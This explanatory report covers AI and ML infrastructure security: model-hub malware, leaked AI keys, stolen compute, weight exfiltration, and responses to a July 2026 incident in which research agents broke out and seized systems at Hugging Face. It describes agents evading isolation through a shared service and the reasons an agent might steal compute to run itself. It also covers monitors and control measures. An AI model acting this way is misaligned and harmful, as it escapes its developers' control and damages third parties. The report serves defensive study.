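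Model hubs open strangers' files, as email providers and photo-sharing sites do, but hubs handle more code. Some models and datasets can't be used without running programs that come with them, and hubs also host complete applications. On Hugging Face, an app can contain nearly any software its developer chooses. ModelScope, a Chinese hub, requires developers to build on software packages it has approved, which should rule out some harmful apps but also gives honest developers less freedom.

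Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, scanned 972,546 public apps on these two platforms and a third, Replicate, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University or the Chinese security company QI-ANXIN.

| What the scan found | Apps | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date software with a known serious flaw | 139,475 | 14.3% |
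| Exposed access tokens | 4,846 | 0.5% |
| Cryptocurrency-mining code | 43 | 0.004% |
| Apparent backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) | 27 | 0.003% |

Carelessness was far more common than malice. The first row comes from a check of version numbers, so it shows how many developers had failed to update their software. Many of those apps may not be exploitable in practice. The counts in the last two rows are probably too low, because people who hide malicious code try to evade scans like this one.

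The scan flagged 936 apps that might leak credentials even though their developers had followed the platforms' official guidance on handling them. The researchers checked 500 of these apps by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. If the rest leaked at the same rate, about 176 of the 936 apps had a leak.

Hubs also make it easy to copy someone else's app, including its faults. One backdoor stayed online for more than a year and spread to a second account when somebody duplicated the app. An access token belonging to Replicate's own team was in the official app that first contained it and in 76 others. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the platforms and developers, and Hugging Face paid them $2,369 in rewards.

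### A fake OpenAI model

In May 2026, someone uploaded a malicious imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the upload copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and told users to run a program that stole data from Windows computers. The imitation became the top trending item on the site, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it.

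The 244,000 figure counts downloads, and HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, considers it "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the upload, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. The files did harm only if the user ran the program on Windows. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many people ran it, and the number of victims could be a very small fraction of the download count.

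The program collected saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Its makers used the hub to reach people's computers and, as far as HiddenLayer reports, showed no interest in GPUs or private models. An attack on users of npm, a site where programmers share JavaScript code, had used some of the same internet infrastructure, and HiddenLayer thinks the two campaigns may be connected. If so, the attackers saw Hugging Face as one more popular place to plant malware.

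### Exposed keys at AI companies and banks

The July agents began their attack on Hugging Face with keys that its users had left in public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Hugging Face keys leaked more than 130,000 times, according to GitGuardian's *AI secrets spread fast*.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. In 2025, it found 28,649,024 new secrets of all kinds on the public part of GitHub, the code-sharing site. AI secrets made up about 4.5% of these. The total rose by 34%, and AI secrets grew more than twice as fast. The growth in AI secrets may simply reflect how many more people now use AI services.

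SC Media also reports that keys for supporting tools, such as software that coordinates agents or stores documents for them, were five times more likely to leak than keys for core services like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Many of those tools would be of little use to an agent that needed somewhere to run.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns against treating counts like these as complete. They depend on what the company defines as a secret, which kinds its software can recognise and how it handles duplicates. They may also include keys that no longer work.

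Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) avoided the last problem in *Keys on Doormats* by testing the keys they found. They searched about 10 million popular websites for credentials to 14 services, then used harmless requests to check which still worked. They found 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, of which 181 worked. Across all 14 services, 1,748 credentials worked, and these can be grouped by purpose.

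| Kind of service | Working keys found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI models (OpenAI only) | 181 | 10% |
| Cloud services (four providers) | 405 | 23% |
| Payments (two providers) | 411 | 24% |
| Email and messaging (five providers) | 575 | 33% |
| Code hosting and link shortening (two providers) | 176 | 10% |

This is probably the closest thing to a direct comparison between AI and other services, but it can't show which kind of key is most likely to leak. The researchers chose the 14 services, and only one was an AI company. The counts also don't account for how many keys each service has in use. The search found 277 working keys for the payment company Stripe and 181 for OpenAI. If, hypothetically, two million Stripe keys and one million OpenAI keys were in use, the rate would be about 139 per million for Stripe and 181 per million for OpenAI, so OpenAI would have the higher rate despite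 the lower count.

The study does show that banks make the same mistakes. One exposed key gave full control over several cloud services at a bank that regulators consider important to the stability of the financial system. Another belonged to a company that supplies a national banking network, and gave access to the software used by that country's main banks. A third belonged to a national energy provider. All three removed or cancelled the keys after the researchers wrote to them.

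In the two weeks after the researchers began sending warnings, the number of OpenAI keys exposed on websites fell by 71%, from 153 to 44, compared with 50% for all services. But many website owners deleted the key from the page without cancelling it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

Showing that ML infrastructure is unusually weak would require comparing the rates of break-ins at ML companies and at banks of similar value, or testing the same agents against both. There seems to be no published study of either kind, so the claim remains unproven. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that Hugging Face considered the flaws in the July incident familiar ones that a capable human attacker could also have found, which suggests that the weaknesses were ordinary.

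### Shared machines, broad permissions and old keys

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on the same hardware so that expensive GPUs don't sit idle. Each customer's security then depends on the barriers between the programs. Containers, the lighter kind of barrier, give each program its own files, but the programs still share the core of the operating system. Virtual machines are usually harder to break out of because each has its own operating system.

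These barriers have failed before. Replicate once mistakenly put several apps on a shared network, which could have allowed an attacker to steal private models. But Gu and colleagues later tested Replicate, Hugging Face and ModelScope for known failures of isolation between apps and found none. Modal's barriers also held in July, when, according to OpenAI, agents took over one customer's environment through the customer's own application. Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way".

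Permissions may be a bigger problem than shared hardware. A training job has to read data, use machines and save weights, and it's tempting to give it one credential that allows all three. Demir and colleagues checked what the 119 working GitHub keys in their study could reach. Together the keys gave access to 9,720 code repositories. One key could reach 3,496 of them and others none, so the number of leaked keys is a poor measure of how much an attacker could do with them.

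Keys also tend to stay public and keep working for a long time. Those in Demir and colleagues' study had been public for 12 months on average. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

An agent probably couldn't keep using a stolen key for that long, however. These figures mostly describe keys that nobody had noticed, and the cost of running a large model could alert the owner. Old keys therefore help an agent gain access more than they help it keep that access.

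### What human thieves do with stolen compute

Criminals have been stealing cloud computing power for years. In its *Threat Horizons* report of November 2021, Google examined 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud and found that intruders had used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency. The sample is small and comes from one company, but it suggests that intruders often wanted the computing power itself, as well as a way to reach data.

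Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security, estimated in 2022 that one group mining cryptocurrency on stolen machines cost its victims $53 for every $1 it earned, so the group could profit only because the victims were paying for the computing.

In 2024, Sysdig described a crime it called "LLMjacking", in which thieves use stolen cloud credentials to run commercial AI models at the owner's expense, often to sell access to others. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, assuming heavy, continuous use of one account.

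Criminals also target trained models. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Sysdig found a version of the ransomware Jadepuffer aimed specifically at AI models on company networks. Ransomware makes files unusable until the owner pays, and models are suitable targets because they are expensive to train and may not be backed up. Sysdig had earlier described Jadepuffer as the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent, but the agent was serving an extortionist, so the attack is evidence of the extortionist's goals rather than the agent's own.

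Human thieves are an imperfect comparison for AI agents because most thieves care about what they can sell. To a miner, $53 of computing was worth $1. An agent that could use the same machines to run itself or finish its work might get much closer to the full $53, so it could have a reason to steal compute that most criminals would ignore. The ransomware group can profit from locking up a model it can't run, but an agent would gain nothing from doing so unless it also wanted money.

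An agent might also be harder to notice than a gang that resells access, which has reason to use an account as heavily as possible before the owner closes it. An agent that needed only the seven GPUs in the earlier example would cost the owner about $504 a day, roughly one ninetieth of Sysdig's worst case. A large company might not notice that on its cloud bill for some time.

Human crime therefore supports a modest version of the prediction. Stolen compute and AI keys are valuable to intruders, who know how to find them. But most of these criminals still want money. The fake OpenAI model, for example, collected passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from its victims. The criminals' behaviour gives no reason to expect that someone who could steal money just as easily would prefer to target ML infrastructure.

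### Model weights and RAND's five levels

Weights are much harder to carry away than keys because the files are so large. The 2,000 GB of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier table is about 2,700 times the size of the 731 MB file that agents downloaded during the July attack. A developer can make use of this by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights:

time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ permitted speed.

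Copying 2,000 GB of model weights takes about five and a half hours at 100 MB a second and 23 days at 1 MB a second. Even if the thief first compressed the model to half a byte per parameter, copying it at the slower speed would take nearly six days, during which someone might notice. Limiting transfer speed would not protect an API key, which is only a short line of text.

Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of the protections described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. The company wanted to make theft harder for most attackers, but its standard at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders. That exception matters here because an AI agent working on a developer's own systems starts from a position much like an employee's.

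The best-known scale for judging such protections comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The report defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
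| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that developers could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to get there. Their more immediate advice included keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them.

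The levels are based on human attackers and what their attacks cost. Level 3 in the report corresponds to roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to $1 million. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against the UK AI Security Institute's test network took about five hours and cost around $50. That network was undefended, but attacks that once required a criminal organisation are still becoming affordable to almost anyone. A developer that met one of the lower levels in 2024 can't assume that the same measures still stop the same share of attackers.

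OpenAI's report on the July incident is a rare public account of how a developer handles weights in an emergency. By July 23, the company had stopped work involving the family of research models behind the attack and locked down their weights. It later moved the saved versions into restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

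These steps resemble RAND's advice to keep weights in few places. They also imply that copies were previously available where research was done, while agents were gaining administrator control of nearby systems. OpenAI reports no theft of weights, but its account doesn't establish whether its security prevented theft or the agents were busy with their test.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI changed

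Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials the agents had reached. It then started replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened controls on which programs can run on its clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials that each give as little access as possible. The replacement for a leaked key can leak too, but if it expires after an hour, it is of little use to someone who finds it the next day.

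The company also had trouble investigating the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights that it could run on its own machines, and worked through the records in hours. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

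OpenAI's changes focus on isolation. High-risk agents must now run inside virtual machines with two separate sets of network controls. The company is also restricting which outside addresses its research systems can reach, and isolating or replacing shared services that agents could use to get around the barriers. OpenAI had finished some of this work when it published its report and was still doing the rest.

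OpenAI stresses that the layers must be independent, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers. If they fail independently, its chance of getting past all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that some shared service offers a way around all of them at once. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%.

The shared service makes the system about 50 times weaker, and adding a fourth layer would barely help. In July, an internal service that many agents were allowed to use had roughly this role.

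The number of agents also matters. If 700 agents each made one independent attempt to get past a barrier that stops 99.9% of attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰). The July agents shared what they learned, which probably made their attempts more effective than independent ones. Developers therefore can't rely on barriers alone and also have to detect attempts as they happen.

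Hugging Face and OpenAI had both received warnings that they didn't act on quickly enough. Hugging Face's security system connected the signs of the attack but failed to alert the staff on call, according to Tech Trenches. The company says a serious signal now reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI is extending its use of AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning as they work. It says the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

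An alarm also has to lead to action, but OpenAI's alert in June did not. Under the new rules, when a monitor raises one of its most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
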